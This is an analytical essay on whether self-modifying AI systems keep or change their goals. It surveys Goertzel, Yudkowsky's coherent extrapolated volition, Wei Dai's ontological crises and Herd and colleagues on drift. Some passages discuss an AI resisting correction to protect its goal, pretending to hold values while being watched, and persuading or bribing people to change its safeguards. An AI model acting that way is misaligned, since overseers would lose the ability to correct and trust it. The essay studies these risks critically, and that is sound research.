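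An agent and its world take shape in the same process. Some cognitive scientists hold that a living thing's basic value is to preserve its own identity. Weinbaum and Veitas argue instead that most individuals have "fluid" identities. A string quartet that replaces one player every few years may have no founding member left after twenty years, though it kept three of its four players at each change. Similarly, a mind might gradually become radically different without any moment at which the old mind stopped existing.

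Values also form during development. Weinbaum and Veitas give the example of a price in a large market. At first, different buyers and sellers agree on different prices for the same good. As news of these bargains spreads, the differences shrink, and a common price forms that nobody set in advance. Once an individual keeps a value steady, as a body does with its temperature, the value becomes part of the individual's identity and becomes hard to change.

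The market is an awkward example because only the price is new. The buyers already wanted to pay less, and the sellers already wanted to receive more. Weinbaum and Veitas could reply that these wishes formed earlier, among simpler parts, since in their theory each level is built from the individuals of the level below. At the start of the process, they assume only that some interactions tend to repeat and become habits. This gives them an account of how values could arise where there were none, but the price example does not test it.

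They also sketch a measure of intelligence that doesn't mention a goal. It combines two quantities. The integration of a population *P* of interacting parts is

I(*P*) = Σ H(*p*ᵢ) − H(*P*),

where H(*p*ᵢ) is the uncertainty about one part alone, in bits, and H(*P*) is the uncertainty about all the parts together. If the parts are independent, I(*P*) is zero, and it grows as they come to depend on one another. The other quantity, operational complexity, is meant to capture how many different things the whole population can do. To find it, one divides *P* into two groups in every possible way and measures how much information each group carries about the other. One then averages the results for groups of the same size and adds up the averages.

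If four switches are each equally likely to be on or off and all four always match, their integration is 3 bits and their complexity is 2. If they form two matching pairs, integration falls to 2 and complexity rises to about 2.33. So the formula gives a higher complexity when there is some variety, as Weinbaum and Veitas wanted. But it gives four independent switches a complexity of 0, although Weinbaum and Veitas write that independent parts have the highest complexity. They also don't say how to combine integration and complexity into a single score, and they list measuring open-ended intelligence as an unsolved problem.

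Neither quantity depends on what the switches are for. This suits a theory of intelligence without given goals, but it means that a higher score is no reason to welcome a change. A mind could become more integrated and more complex while turning into something its earlier self would have hated.

Weinbaum and Veitas call their approach complementary to the usual one and do not deny that agents with fixed goals can exist. They admit that open-ended intelligence seems inherently unpredictable in its results and therefore hard to use for a purpose. They also express interest in systems that combine it with given goals.

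Weinbaum went further when he told Goertzel that competence and goals "cannot seriously be decoupled". He granted that people could force future intelligent agents to follow rigid goals, but compared this with slavery and said such stories have no happy end. If people can do this, a competent mind can have an imposed goal, which is close to the orthogonality thesis. Weinbaum's objection would then be that imposing the goal is wrong and dangerous. The comparison also suggests that the arrangement would not last, since slaves had wishes of their own. But that assumes the AI would have wishes beyond its imposed goal, and under the orthogonality thesis it could have none.

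### Where an AI's new goals might come from

The analogy with children did not settle what could give an AI new interests, as DNA does for children. Pei Wang, another AGI researcher, has described one possible source: a goal derived from another goal may become independent of it. The heating agent discussed earlier kept its fuel tank full in order to warm a room. With unlimited time, it could check before every delivery that more fuel would still help warm the room. If it were short of time, it might skip the check and keep filling the tank as an end in itself, even after someone had installed an electric heater.

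This needs no inherited machinery, and any real machine would have limited time. But the agent's goals change here because it has stopped thinking about what the fuel is for. This makes it more likely that an AI's goals will change, but it doesn't show that the new goals rest on a better understanding. Wang may not want to claim that they do. He defines intelligence as adapting to unpredictable situations with limited resources, and Goertzel, in *Open-Ended Motivations for AGIs, Humans and Beyond*, guesses that Wang would call fundamental transformation important but separate from intelligence.

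Goertzel's own design lets knowledge influence goals more directly. In that later essay, he explains that OpenCog can store its reward function in the same form as the rest of its knowledge, so the system can revise the function as it thinks, partly through activity that serves no goal. He contrasts this with AI systems whose designers hard-code the reward function.

Goertzel also objects to reducing each action to one number. Suppose a medical AI tells patients bad news bluntly, and this is worth 10 to half of them and −10 to the other half. The expected reward is 0, the same as for saying nothing. Goertzel would have the AI keep track of both outcomes, because it may find that it has defined the action or the reward badly. It might learn which patients want bluntness, or decide that honesty and comfort are different kinds of reward.

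An ordinary utility maximiser could learn to tell the patients apart, since that only improves its model. Dividing the reward in two changes what the AI counts as good, and something has to guide that change. Goertzel proposes guiding it with two aims, that the system maintain itself as an individual and that it grow into something broader that it cannot yet comprehend. He would also have it enable other systems to do the same. He points out that the first two aims contradict each other, because staying the same hinders change and change threatens survival. He therefore suggests reasoning about them with paraconsistent logic, in which a statement can be both true and false without making every other statement true. He writes that "Future me is the same as past me" is such a statement for a person who is really growing.

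This brings back a goal given in advance, which is that the AI maintain itself. Goertzel calls this the core goal of every open-ended intelligence and regards most other goals as means to it. But what counts as maintaining itself also depends on a world model. In his rough formal version, an observer decides whether a later system is a continuation of an earlier one. If the AI's ideas about minds and individuals change, it has to work out again what maintaining itself means, and so it has to revise the aims that were supposed to guide its revisions.

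Goertzel doubts that anyone could predict what such a mind will want, even if it has these aims. An observer can often identify a goal it was pursuing in hindsight, but Goertzel thinks this is generally impossible or infeasible before the mind has transformed itself.

Goertzel also uses the pair of aims against Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a superintelligence whose only goal is to turn everything into paperclips. He argues that an open-ended intelligence would not adopt this goal, because filling the universe with paperclips would destroy the system itself. He concedes that a paperclip maximiser might still be possible, but would class it as a runaway physical process, like an atom bomb, rather than a general intelligence. People who fear such a machine could accept this label and be just as worried.

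### Whether changes in people are a guide

The critics' best evidence comes from humans. Goertzel described a person's goals as ideas, held by the person or posed for them by others, that shift constantly and have only a limited influence on what the person does. He noted that economists have long struggled to fit human behaviour to utility functions, even though one would expect the fit to be best in economics.

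None of this shows that goals ought to change. A man who drinks more every year may come to care more about alcohol than about his children. Experience has changed his goals, but few people would call that growth. Even Goertzel, who regarded evolution by natural selection as open-ended intelligence, found it extremely cruel and wasteful by his human ethical standards. He hoped that future minds would share its openness but not its cruelty, so he was using present values to judge how values should change. He also thought people had little choice, because intelligence would escape any limits they tried to set. If he is right, trying to keep an AI's goals fixed is futile, but the goals that replace them could still be worse.

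Gillis's *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016) argues against the orthogonality thesis using the idea of an "ontological crisis", MIRI researchers' term for a threat to an AI's goals. Gillis starts from the observation that most people carry on after their world view collapses, though a few kill themselves or join a cult. Gillis attributes this resilience to people's lack of a single, consistent utility function, which looks like a defect.

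According to Gillis, a person is slightly different in the morning and in the evening, with different desires strongest at each time. Each version of the person deals with a disturbing discovery in its own way, perhaps by falling back on whatever lesser desires still make sense. Some cope better than others, and the versions later merge. People also imagine other people's points of view and retain parts of them. All of this makes a mind more resilient and lets the person's values change.

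Gillis then applies the idea to an AI that suddenly becomes superintelligent. Such an AI would have to make scientific breakthroughs and work out how human minds function, and these discoveries would cause ontological crises in it. If a mind can survive such crises only by letting its values change, then any AI able to do pioneering science must be open to value drift. An AI that held firmly to the goal of making paperclips could not do the necessary research, so people would see it growing and could destroy it in time.

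The weak point is the word "only", which Gillis offers as an assumption. The simpler agents already described can cope with discoveries in other ways. The heating agent uses a bridge law to keep its goal when it learns about molecules. An agent that can believe only in classical atoms never changes its utility function, and it could still make discoveries in the real world even though its goal would concern an imaginary one. The argument is stronger against an agent whose goal has become undefined, because such an agent has no basis for choosing one experiment over another. Even then, its designers could give it several goals, an advantage Gillis describes in humans, so that some still made sense when others failed. Those goals would not have to be free to change without limit.

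The human evidence also concerns whether people survive a crisis of belief, which is easier than keeping their values through it. A believer who loses her faith and builds a contented life has survived the crisis, even if her former self would have disapproved of what she now cares about.

Gillis's argument is meant to rule out machines that keep paperclips as their goal, not to show that minds with changing values would be safe. It leaves "huge classes of dangerous AI". A paperclip maximiser that became dangerous would first have switched to some other goal, possibly a stranger one.

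## Whether an agent that can change itself would keep its goal

According to the goal-preservation argument, the heating agent refuses an update that would make it want a cold room. This assumes that the agent can foresee what the update will do and can score the result by its present goal, but a new world model can undermine both assumptions.

### Judging a change before it happens

Herd, Read and colleagues, in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (2018), illustrate the argument with an implant that would keep a person in constant ecstasy, switching off only long enough for her to look after her physical needs. She accepts the implant if she wants the greatest total of future rewards, but refuses it if she decides by her present goals, because she foresees that she would stop caring about them and not achieve them.

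An AI that judged changes by its present goals would likewise refuse, even if it correctly predicted that it would give itself very high scores afterwards.

Learning is different from an implant, because an agent can't describe a world model it doesn't have yet. Suppose the heating agent keeps its room warm 80 per cent of the time and is considering whether to study more physics. If "warm room" still has a clear meaning afterwards, better predictions will raise this to 95 per cent. If the meaning is lost, the agent will stop heating the room on purpose, and the room will be warm only 30 per cent of the time. Let *q* be the probability that the meaning survives. Studying is then worth

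0.95*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*),

which is more than 0.8 if *q* is above about 0.77. An agent that wanted only to protect its goal could therefore have good reason to risk losing it.

The agent has no reliable way to estimate *q*. It could find that the goal survived nine of its last ten changes of model, which would make studying worth 0.885. But it would be judging those changes by its current understanding of the goal. If it misread the goal during one of them, it would now count that change as a success.

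Suppose it does study, and learns that two things it had treated as one can come apart. A person sitting between cold walls loses heat to them and can feel chilly in warm air, while a radiant panel can keep her comfortable in cool air. The agent's old model had a single entry, "warm room". The new one offers two ways to read it:

| What "warm room" means | Heat the air | Switch on the panel |
|---|---|---|
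| The air is warm | 1 | 0 |
| A person in the room feels warm | 0 | 1 |

The old goal doesn't favour either row. If the agent gives each reading a probability of one half, both actions score 0.5. Goal preservation doesn't help it choose, because an agent that already accepts one reading will regard a switch to the other as a loss. It could even make things worse, because an agent that adopts the air-temperature reading by accident will have a reason to resist anyone who later tries to correct it, unless it also has a goal of finding out what its makers meant.

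The argument could still be right about changes that an agent can foresee and describe. But the agent in the table has to decide what its goal is before it can defend that goal.

### The dispute over a trivial goal

In their 2012 dialogue, Muehlhauser and Goertzel discussed whether a superintelligence might spend its existence rearranging every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse, an example Goertzel raised. He had long defined intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments, so a machine that managed this would be highly intelligent by his definition. But he thought the goal was stupid and said it was out of harmony with the cosmos.

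Muehlhauser replied that the goal was stupid only by the standard of Goertzel's own goals. To avoid the word "stupid", he asked whether a machine with far more than human ability would decide to change a utility function that favoured Mickey Mouse shapes. He thought this unlikely, for the reasons Omohundro had given.

Goertzel doubted that such a machine was possible. He argued that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so a real intelligent system may have to rely partly on implicit processes that interact with the outside world in complicated ways. Such a system might naturally drift away from some goals and towards others. He had a strong intuition that it would drift away from the Mickey Mouse goal, but admitted he had no rigorous argument for this and said Muehlhauser's institute had none for the opposite view. Muehlhauser then dropped the subject so they could move on.

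Muehlhauser and Goertzel were partly answering different questions. Muehlhauser asked what the machine would decide, whereas Goertzel described a change that happens without anyone choosing it. A man may want to keep his French and still forget it through lack of practice. Omohundro's reasoning implies that a machine would have a motive to guard against drift, but not that it would notice the drift in time.

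Goertzel's argument also doesn't explain why a machine would abandon only the stupid goal. If pursuing an explicit goal takes a lot of resources, that is as true of helping people as of making Mickey Mouse shapes. Goertzel tried to fill this gap by roughly defining a stupid goal as one that a highly intelligent system would be very unlikely to end up with if it interacted freely with the universe and could revise its top-level goals in the light of experience. But Muehlhauser had asked about a system that would choose not to revise its goals.

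They also disagreed about whether an AI could avoid the problem by limiting how much it changed itself. Goertzel had proposed an "AI Nanny", a machine somewhat more intelligent than people that would watch over humanity. Muehlhauser and his co-author Anna Salamon had suggested that its builders would first have to make its goals survive radical self-modification. Goertzel saw no need for this because he thought a machine could be well above human intelligence without an architecture designed for radical change. Such a design would remove the danger that the Nanny rewrites its own goals. But the Nanny would still learn, and studying physics was enough to cause trouble for the heating agent, which hadn't rewritten any of its code.

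### Whether competition favours changeable goals

In his 2015 essay, Goertzel gave another reason to doubt that powerful AIs would keep their goals. Suppose system A may build any successor it can think of, while system B may build only successors that continue its own identity. A has more designs to choose from, so its successor will probably win a contest between them. Goertzel thought a fixed utility function would be a similar handicap. He expected systems that cared only about making the most powerful successors to win a struggle for power.

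But keeping a goal restricts an agent much less than keeping an identity. The heating agent could replace itself with a machine with different hardware, a different way of reasoning and none of its memories, as long as the new machine also kept the room warm. A founder who wants her hospital to treat the poor can choose a successor who shares that aim but is unlike her in every other way. An agent that preserves its goal can therefore use nearly every design that its rival can.

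An agent that wants to keep its goal has to make sure that each successor shares it, and this takes time. Suppose A skips this check and its successors are always twice as capable as their makers, while B spends so much time checking that its successors are only 1.8 times as capable. After ten generations, A's line will be about 2.9 times as capable as B's. A small difference in each generation can thus add up to a decisive advantage, although B could make up for it by starting with three times A's capability.

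A change of world model puts B at a further disadvantage. B must work out what its goal means in the new model before it can act safely, whereas a system with no goal to preserve can use the new model immediately. This seems to be the strongest form of Goertzel's argument, though he didn't put it this way.

However, a system that builds successors with other goals has not won anything by its own standards. If A wanted to cure diseases and its victorious descendants want to collect stamps, the diseases remain. A would have a reason to take this risk only if it expected to lose everything otherwise. Even a line of systems that wins because each one cares only about making powerful successors has kept that goal. Competition may favour minds that change nearly everything else about themselves, but any descendant that lost interest in power would fall behind.

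Goertzel did not think a simple contest among powerful AIs was very likely. He thought future superintelligences might instead merge into a network of minds with little sense of separate identity. He raised the contest mainly to argue against Omohundro. In the 2012 dialogue, he had said that Omohundro's case for basic drives depends on a population of distinct AIs competing for resources. That may be true of some of those drives, but an agent alone in the universe would still have a reason to protect its goal.

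### Goertzel's own search for stable goals

Goertzel criticized fixed goals, but he also worked for many years on the problem of preserving goals. Goertzel (2008) announced a speculative paper on how self-modifying systems might preserve their goals, in which he already used the term "goal drift". He warned that the paper proved nothing despite its equations.

In their 2012 paper, Goertzel and Pitt advised developers to depart from the human model in this one respect. People adopt and drop goals, pursue conflicting ones at once, and often misjudge what they want. They also tend to abuse power when unsupervised. Goertzel and Pitt thought it risky to give the same motivational system to a machine that might be far more powerful than any person. They also thought it hard to predict how that system would work in a machine without a human body or upbringing.

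Goertzel and Pitt recommended giving an AGI a few explicit top goals and letting it derive subgoals from them. These goals would govern a significant part of its activity, but not all of it. They hoped to keep the goals relatively stable by embedding each one in a network of related concepts. If the system lost a goal, the surrounding concepts might still guide it in much the same way. For example, someone who forgot the word "honesty" but remembered all about lies, promises and trust would probably still behave honestly.

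Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged that the network also shapes what the goal means. So although the network protects the goal from deletion, the goal's meaning may change whenever the system revises the concepts around it. They wanted one top goal to be to understand the other top goals better, which is close to Yudkowsky's early proposal that an AI treat its stated goal as a hypothesis.

Goertzel (2014), in *GOLEM*, went further towards MIRI's aim. GOLEM, or "goal-oriented learning meta-architecture", is a structure that developers could put around various AGI systems. Goertzel argued informally that a GOLEM system might keep its initial goals while radically improving its intelligence. He wanted a system that would be "probably beneficial" and "almost surely not destructive". In the dialogue with Muehlhauser, he had claimed the design was greater progress towards friendly AI than anything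 the Singularity Institute had published, but he also said it might never be feasible to build.

### A goal that improves itself

Goertzel later considered a system whose goal includes improving that same goal. In simplified form, the goal is

G = {achieve A; create G₁ so that G₁ > G and G ⇒ G₁; fulfil G₁}.

A might be a world in which all sentient beings experience growth, joy and choice. G₁ > G means that the new goal, G₁, adds something to the old goal, G, and G ⇒ G₁ means that the new goal fulfils the spirit of the old one. G₁ then leads to G₂ in the same way. Small errors could accumulate along this series until the goal was nothing like the original.

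Goertzel asked when the series of goals would converge, so that each late goal hardly differs from the next. The series would need a limit, G∞, to which the system could add something and get G∞ back. Only an infinite goal can have this property, just as adding another 1 to the front of an endless list of 1s leaves the list unchanged. Goertzel described such goals with a version of set theory in which a set can contain itself, and proposed a way to measure the distance between them. He thought it plausible that the series converges by this measure, but did not prove it.

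If the series of self-modifications does converge, an extremely powerful mind that has already revised itself many times may keep its goals roughly constant from then on. But people would probably start the series with goals like their own. Goertzel compared the process to drawing a Koch snowflake, which starts as a triangle and gains ever smaller triangles along its sides. The first few shapes differ a good deal, but by the hundredth, each shape is almost the same as the next. He knew of no reason why self-modification would not radically change human-like goals. So even if the series converges, the goals may stabilise only after they no longer resemble anything people would recognise.

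### Goals about how fast goals may change

Goertzel (2024) addressed the speed of change in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*. He rejected making part of an AGI unchangeable because he thought the adaptable parts would often find ways around the fixed ones, and a capable system might persuade or bribe somebody to alter them. He also did not trust other AIs as guards, because they would need suitable motives too.

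He proposed instead to give the system a metagoal, or goal about its goals, closely connected with the rest of its thinking. Let G(*t*) be its goals at time *t*, and let *d* measure the distance between two sets of goals. The metagoal is to modify itself so that

d(G(*t* + N), G(*t*)) < c · d(G(*t*), G(*t* − N)),

where N is a fixed interval and *c* is less than 1. Each change in the goals should be smaller than the previous one by at least this factor.

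The metagoal guarantees that the goals will settle, but they may settle far from where they began. If *c* is 0.9 and the first change has size 1, the next is at most 0.9, the one after that at most 0.81, and the total can approach 10. If *c* is 0.99, the total can approach 100.

In practice, Goertzel expected random events to keep the goals fluctuating slightly. He therefore represented the system by a probability distribution over all its possible states, including its goals, and used a function F to turn the distribution for one period into the distribution for the next. If F always brings any two distributions closer together by at least a fixed factor, then by the contraction mapping theorem, applying F repeatedly leads to a single distribution that F leaves unchanged. A system that had reached this distribution would show the same overall pattern from one period to the next, even as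 its thoughts and actions varied.

Taken literally, this theorem implies that the makers' goals would eventually have no influence on the system's goals, because the final distribution is the same whatever the starting point. If two otherwise identical systems were governed by the same F, and one began with the goal of warming rooms and the other with the goal of cooling them, then in the long run the first would be as likely as the second to have any given goal. To preserve what the makers wanted, the dynamics would have to depend permanently on the original goals, for example through an unchanging record of them. Goertzel's reasons for distrusting unchangeable parts would then apply to that record.

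He also described metagoals for "moderated goal evolution", which let the goals keep changing at a moderate pace. This fits his view of development better, but it doesn't limit how far the goals can eventually move. Goals that moved by 0.01 each month in the same direction would have moved by 1 after 100 months.

Both kinds of metagoal need the distance *d*, which is hard to define in an ontological crisis. The heating agent can compare a target of 20 degrees with one of 21, but to compare "warm air" with "a person feels warm", it needs a measure that covers both its old and new models. The distance is zero if it judges by how the two goals differed in the old model, but the goals are completely opposed if it judges by the actions they lead to in the new one. In Goertzel's most flexible version, the measure may also change gradually. The system then revises its goals along with its standard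 for what counts as a small revision, so it might pass every test while moving steadily away from its starting point.

Goertzel presented his proofs only as sketches, and wrote that nobody could fully solve the problem in a general and realistic way. He favoured a system that lets its goals evolve when this seems manageable and holds them steady when too much is uncertain. Such a system could hold its goals steady when its world model changes, but only if the old goals still determine what it should do.

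MetaMo, a more recent framework, is also meant to let motivation develop without becoming unstable. *About MeTTaMo (Motivational framework)*, a short project description, promises stability, adaptability and ethical alignment in open-ended systems. According to *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026), which builds on MetaMo, the framework treats motivation as a joint state of goals and modulators, which are general settings, such as arousal, that affect how a mind pursues its goals. One process appraises the situation and another makes decisions, and their combined updates to the joint state are meant to be smooth and bounded. This could prevent sudden swings in a system's motivation. Like the metagoals, however, it restricts how motivation changes, and someone would still have to say what a goal means after its terms have changed.

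### Drift that nobody chooses

Herd and colleagues distinguish two ways in which learning can alter what an agent pursues. In motivation drift, the agent comes to value something new, as when a person learns to like mushrooms. In representation drift, it keeps the same value but applies it differently. For example, a person who decides that cows are pets may start to protect them as she protects her dog. She has not decided to change her values, and could truthfully say that she has always cared about pets.

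People are especially prone to motivation drift because anything that reliably predicts a reward can become rewarding itself, much as, in Wang's account, a derived goal can outlive its purpose. To prevent this in an AI, designers could hard-wire its goals and make it check before each action whether that action would achieve them. But Herd and colleagues argue that this makes representation drift more dangerous, because the AI's behavior then depends on how it interprets a few fixed terms. An AI hard-wired to make people happy might behave well for years, then conclude from its growing knowledge of the brain that forcibly giving them heroin would produce more happiness.

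A more humanlike design might cope better. Herd and colleagues discuss Pärnpuu's example of a Christian who loses his faith but still believes in helping the poor. They suggest that he at first helped the poor as a way of following God's word, and gradually came to value helping them for its own sake. The same process makes people collect stamps while their neighbours go hungry, but it may also protect their values when they lose the belief those values came from.

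The AI researcher Richard Loosemore has proposed a similar safeguard, in which very many concepts carry some motivational value. If 100 concepts had equal weight and one changed its meaning completely, the other 99 would still pull the agent in the old direction. This should work well when the agent revises its concepts one at a time, but less well if a single discovery changes most of them together, as losing faith does for a believer whose ideas of duty, guilt and hope all involve God.

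Herd and colleagues conclude that designers face a dilemma. Hard-wired goals prevent motivation drift and make the AI less likely to tamper with its own rewards, but the AI could misinterpret those goals with catastrophic results. Human-like motivation reduces the risk of misinterpretation but increases the risks of drift and reward tampering. Asking the AI to check with people first helps only partly, since the AI must also interpret the instruction "check with me before you do anything I might not like". The chapter reports no experiments, and its explanation of why people keep their values is a hypothesis.

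It does, however, suggest a mechanism for the drift that Goertzel described in 2012 only as an intuition. Predicting the full consequences of every action takes far more computation than relying on what has brought rewards before, and people seem to do it for only some of their decisions. An AI that did it for every thought might be far too slow. Herd and colleagues therefore consider a hybrid, which would use the quick method to select its thoughts but evaluate its actions fully. Such an agent would refuse to install a new goal, because it would evaluate that action against its current goal. But the quick method would determine which subjects the agent thinks about, and so influence what it learns and how its concepts change. The meaning of its goal could therefore change without the agent ever considering an action that it would have rejected under the old meaning.

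The same distinction matters for tests of today's language models. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* points out that in most conversational agents, motivation is only implicit in the prompt or fine-tuning. Researchers can test whether an agent still follows its instructions after a long task, or when a user presses it to do something else. An agent that fails may have lost track of the instruction or given in to the pressure, and neither requires a new world model. To test representation drift, researchers would keep the task length and pressure the same and change what the agent knows. They might tell a group of agents to order only recyclable packaging, then let half of them discover that the local plant can't process some materials labelled recyclable. The other half would read an equally long document about something irrelevant. If only the informed agents changed their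 orders, the cause would be what they had learned. The researchers would still have to decide whether those agents had abandoned the instruction or understood it better.

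## How each side told an acceptable change of values from drift

The researchers would need a standard for good changes to decide whether the packaging agents had abandoned their instruction or understood it better. Designers who want an AI to keep its goal also need one, because they must say which restatements of the goal count as keeping it. Critics who expect goals to grow need one to explain what makes a change an improvement. Each side proposed a standard that refers to how people change when they learn more.

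### What people keep when their world model changes

LessWrong's example of a human ontological crisis is a believer who loses faith. In *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), Wei Dai, a cryptographer who often wrote on the site, thought this was a mild case at most. Dai pointed out that the believer's old model contained gods, the self, other people and lifeless matter. The new model contains all of these except the gods, so nearly everything the believer cared about is still there.

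Dai thought that moving from this everyday model to physics was a much bigger change. He imagined a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house and whose goal is defined in terms of ordinary objects. A prankster replaces its world model with particle physics. The utility function was written for coins, so it returns an error when given particles, and the robot crashes. Human values have the same weakness. People treat pain as if it were a label attached to a person, and someone can be selfish just by treating the "self" entry in their model differently from the others. A mind that modelled only particles would need a detailed description of itself before it could be selfish.

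In Dai's account, people's values don't break down when they learn physics because they never switch to the new model completely. They keep the everyday model and the values that go with it, and add rules for using physics when it helps. A nurse can learn that pain travels along nerve fibres, use this to choose an anaesthetic, and go on caring about the patient without ever having to decide which movements of particles are pain. The implied test is that a person's values should give the same judgments in familiar cases as before.

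Dai thought this arrangement clever but doubted that it would still work if people could copy themselves or merge into group minds. One comment on his post gives the example of someone who wants everyone's views to count equally. If a man makes a million copies of himself, the person who wants equality must decide whether the man now has a million votes, and can't settle this by looking to familiar cases.

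Another commenter thought Dai had made the loss of faith look too easy. A believer who derives every duty from the principle that people ought to do what God wants has no principles left once she stops believing in God. Dai doubted that real believers are like this, since they often disobey what they take to be God's commands. He thought they had other values all along and fall back on those. This is plausible for people, but an AI could easily be like the believer with only one principle, because its designers can give it a single goal and nothing to fall back on.

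A third commenter said he was depressed for about two weeks before he realised it was because he had stopped believing that the universe has a meaning. He recovered by concluding that he cares about things because he is built to care, and he prefers his new outlook to the old one. But a person's satisfaction with their new values is weak evidence that the change was acceptable, because a contented cult member would be satisfied too.

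Dai took seriously the possibility that no answer is right. Many people dislike arbitrary morality, so they would accept a translation of their values into physics only if it followed some principle. There may be no such principle, because evolution put human world models together haphazardly. One reply was that the robot's problem has too many solutions, because a great many new goals would still make it gather coins in its old surroundings. Both points can be true if many translations fit the familiar cases and no principle favours any of them. *Ontological Crises* (2018), a blog post, adds that writing about AI usually uses examples where people can see fairly easily how they would want to resolve the crisis. Success with those examples is weak evidence of success with harder ones.

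### What people would want if they knew more

On MIRI's side, Yudkowsky (2004) gave the fullest standard for acceptable change in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would grant his request without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew the facts, which here is box B.

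Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an AI would work out what everyone would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would then act on the wishes that agree with one another.

Yudkowsky wanted an AI's goals to be stable, but he expected people's stated values to change with knowledge. He thought that people today probably do something they will one day see as they now see slavery. His candidates included keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. He wanted the AI to discover such regrets in advance, and he criticised plans to give an AI a short list of moral principles because their proponents never asked what would happen if the list was wrong. CEV starts with a fixed question to humanity but lets the answer change, and people's extrapolated wishes could even replace the procedure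 with another one.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is close to an ontological crisis. Fred, from an isolated island, hates Steve and decides to kill him, but also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. He hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. Yudkowsky supposes that Fred's wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger over the years, even after he learned that celestial beings are a myth. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the murder, so the AI should not count killing Steve as something Fred wants.

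Here the wish survives even though what Fred used to describe it does not exist. The AI finds this out by predicting Fred's psychology, whereas de Blanc's procedure compares the structure of two world models and takes no account of what anyone wants. But Yudkowsky stipulates that the wish survives. A different Fred might have avoided hatred only because he wanted to qualify as a celestial being, and he would stop trying once he stopped believing the myth. CEV would have to accept that result too, unless this Fred had some other reason to want to be better.

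Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation:

- Spread is how unpredictable the person's later wishes are.
- Muddle is how much the wishes contradict themselves, as when someone would complain whether or not he got a banana.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the later wishes to the person today. At a short distance he would readily agree, at a medium distance he would need long education and argument, and at a long distance he would find the wishes incomprehensible.

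In Yudkowsky's first version, people's distant wishes counted more as reasons to prevent something than as reasons to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's remote future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could grasp. He thought this was a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them destroying the cheesecake that exists. He soon decided that rules like this might make the starting design too hard to correct, and moved them to the list of things that people might choose later. He still required the AI not to guess. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should leave the matter open, call a programmer or shut down. He accepted that humanity might want nothing coherent, and did not want anyone to force a different answer.

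Yudkowsky saw a difficulty with testing for drift by asking whether the earlier person would approve of the change once someone had explained it. He imagined Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Interracial marriage would have disgusted even most abolitionists, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a mistake if it led to such marriages. He was certain that something about a good future would horrify people today. Yet he was reluctant to start an AI that nobody could stop, so he considered a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

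Under CEV, a change of values is acceptable if it follows from the earlier self by steps that this self would recognise as learning or growing, so neither the earlier self nor whichever self comes later has the final say. Yudkowsky warned against defining these steps circularly, for example by asking how a wiser person would define wisdom before saying what "wiser" means. He suggested starting with a person who knows more and thinks faster, asking that person what wisdom is, and repeating the process with the new definition. Different starting definitions might lead to different final answers, which he was willing to accept as long as people ended up somewhere good to live. That condition already assumes some judgement about what is good.

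### Where self-improving people would end up

Goertzel's standard also depends on what people would become. *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* (2016) put forward two theses from his earlier essay on the IEET website.

Goertzel's Value Learning Thesis concerns an AGI that grows from below human intelligence to the human level while its teachers consistently show it some variety of human values in real situations. The AGI has little computing power beyond what it needs to do as they ask. Goertzel thinks it will very probably come to hold those values. He argues that human values are so complicated that having them takes less computation than pretending to have them, just as telling the truth is easier than keeping up a web of lies.

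The comparison with lying makes pretence look harder than it needs to be. An employee who dislikes her firm's code of conduct can follow it perfectly while her manager is watching. She has to know the code, as a sincere employee does, but beyond that she only has to keep track of when someone is watching. Goertzel concedes that the thesis may hold better for some designs than for others. In *Getting Human-Like Values into Advanced OpenCog AGIs* (2015), he applied both theses to his own system, which was then fully designed but only partly implemented, so he could not yet test them on it.

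The Value Evolution Thesis takes over when the AGI starts to improve itself. Let *V* be a human value system. Let H be the probability distribution over the future minds that would come from a population of humans who hold roughly *V* and improve themselves cautiously, and let A be the distribution for an AGI that starts with *V* and does the same. The thesis is that

A ≈ H,

or in Goertzel's words that one distribution will "closely resemble" the other. He does not say how to measure the resemblance.

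"Cautiously" means that the AGI studies each modification beforehand and soon reverses any that is obviously bad. The humans try to accept only changes that seem good by their present values, and allow close peers to undo a change that goes radically against their shared values. *V* must also include a belief in substrate independence, the idea that what matters in a mind is its pattern of organisation, so that a person whose mind moved from a brain to a computer could still be the same person. Goertzel reasons that if humans and AGIs share their values and regard each other as the same kind of being, they will change themselves in much the same ways.

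Goertzel names two ways the thesis, read as a prediction, could turn out false. Substrate independence might be wrong, so that minds made of different materials develop differently whatever they believe. Or tiny initial differences might grow until the descendants of humans and AGIs had nothing in common. He replies to the second possibility by arguing that such chaos would also make the descendants of different humans diverge. The distributions of human and AGI descendants would then both be very wide, but they could still match.

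Goertzel also uses the thesis as a standard. In his essay, he calls it an unusual kind of human-friendliness, and the only kind it makes sense to ask for if intelligence is open-ended. He writes in the published abstract that the two theses together suggest a future "generally desirable in a human sense", although he admits they are far from proven.

The prediction supports the standard only if whatever cautious, self-improving humans would become is good enough. Suppose that one in five such populations would eventually grow indifferent to suffering. An AGI with the same one-in-five chance would satisfy the thesis exactly, although one future in five would be terrible. The power to undo changes gives limited protection, because the people who use it compare each version of a mind with the last one. Goertzel expects small, acceptable steps to add up to minds that their distant ancestors would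 find outrageous, and he compares this with the path from cavemen to modern people. He writes that we may think we have kept the core of the caveman's values, but the caveman might have chosen a different core.

CEV and the Value Evolution Thesis both use as their standard a community that starts with present human values, learns more and develops together. Both authors expect this community to end up with values that would shock people today. They differ most over what to do when the possible futures diverge. Wide divergence is a reason for the AI to stop under CEV, but Goertzel's thesis treats it as harmless as long as human descendants would have diverged equally.

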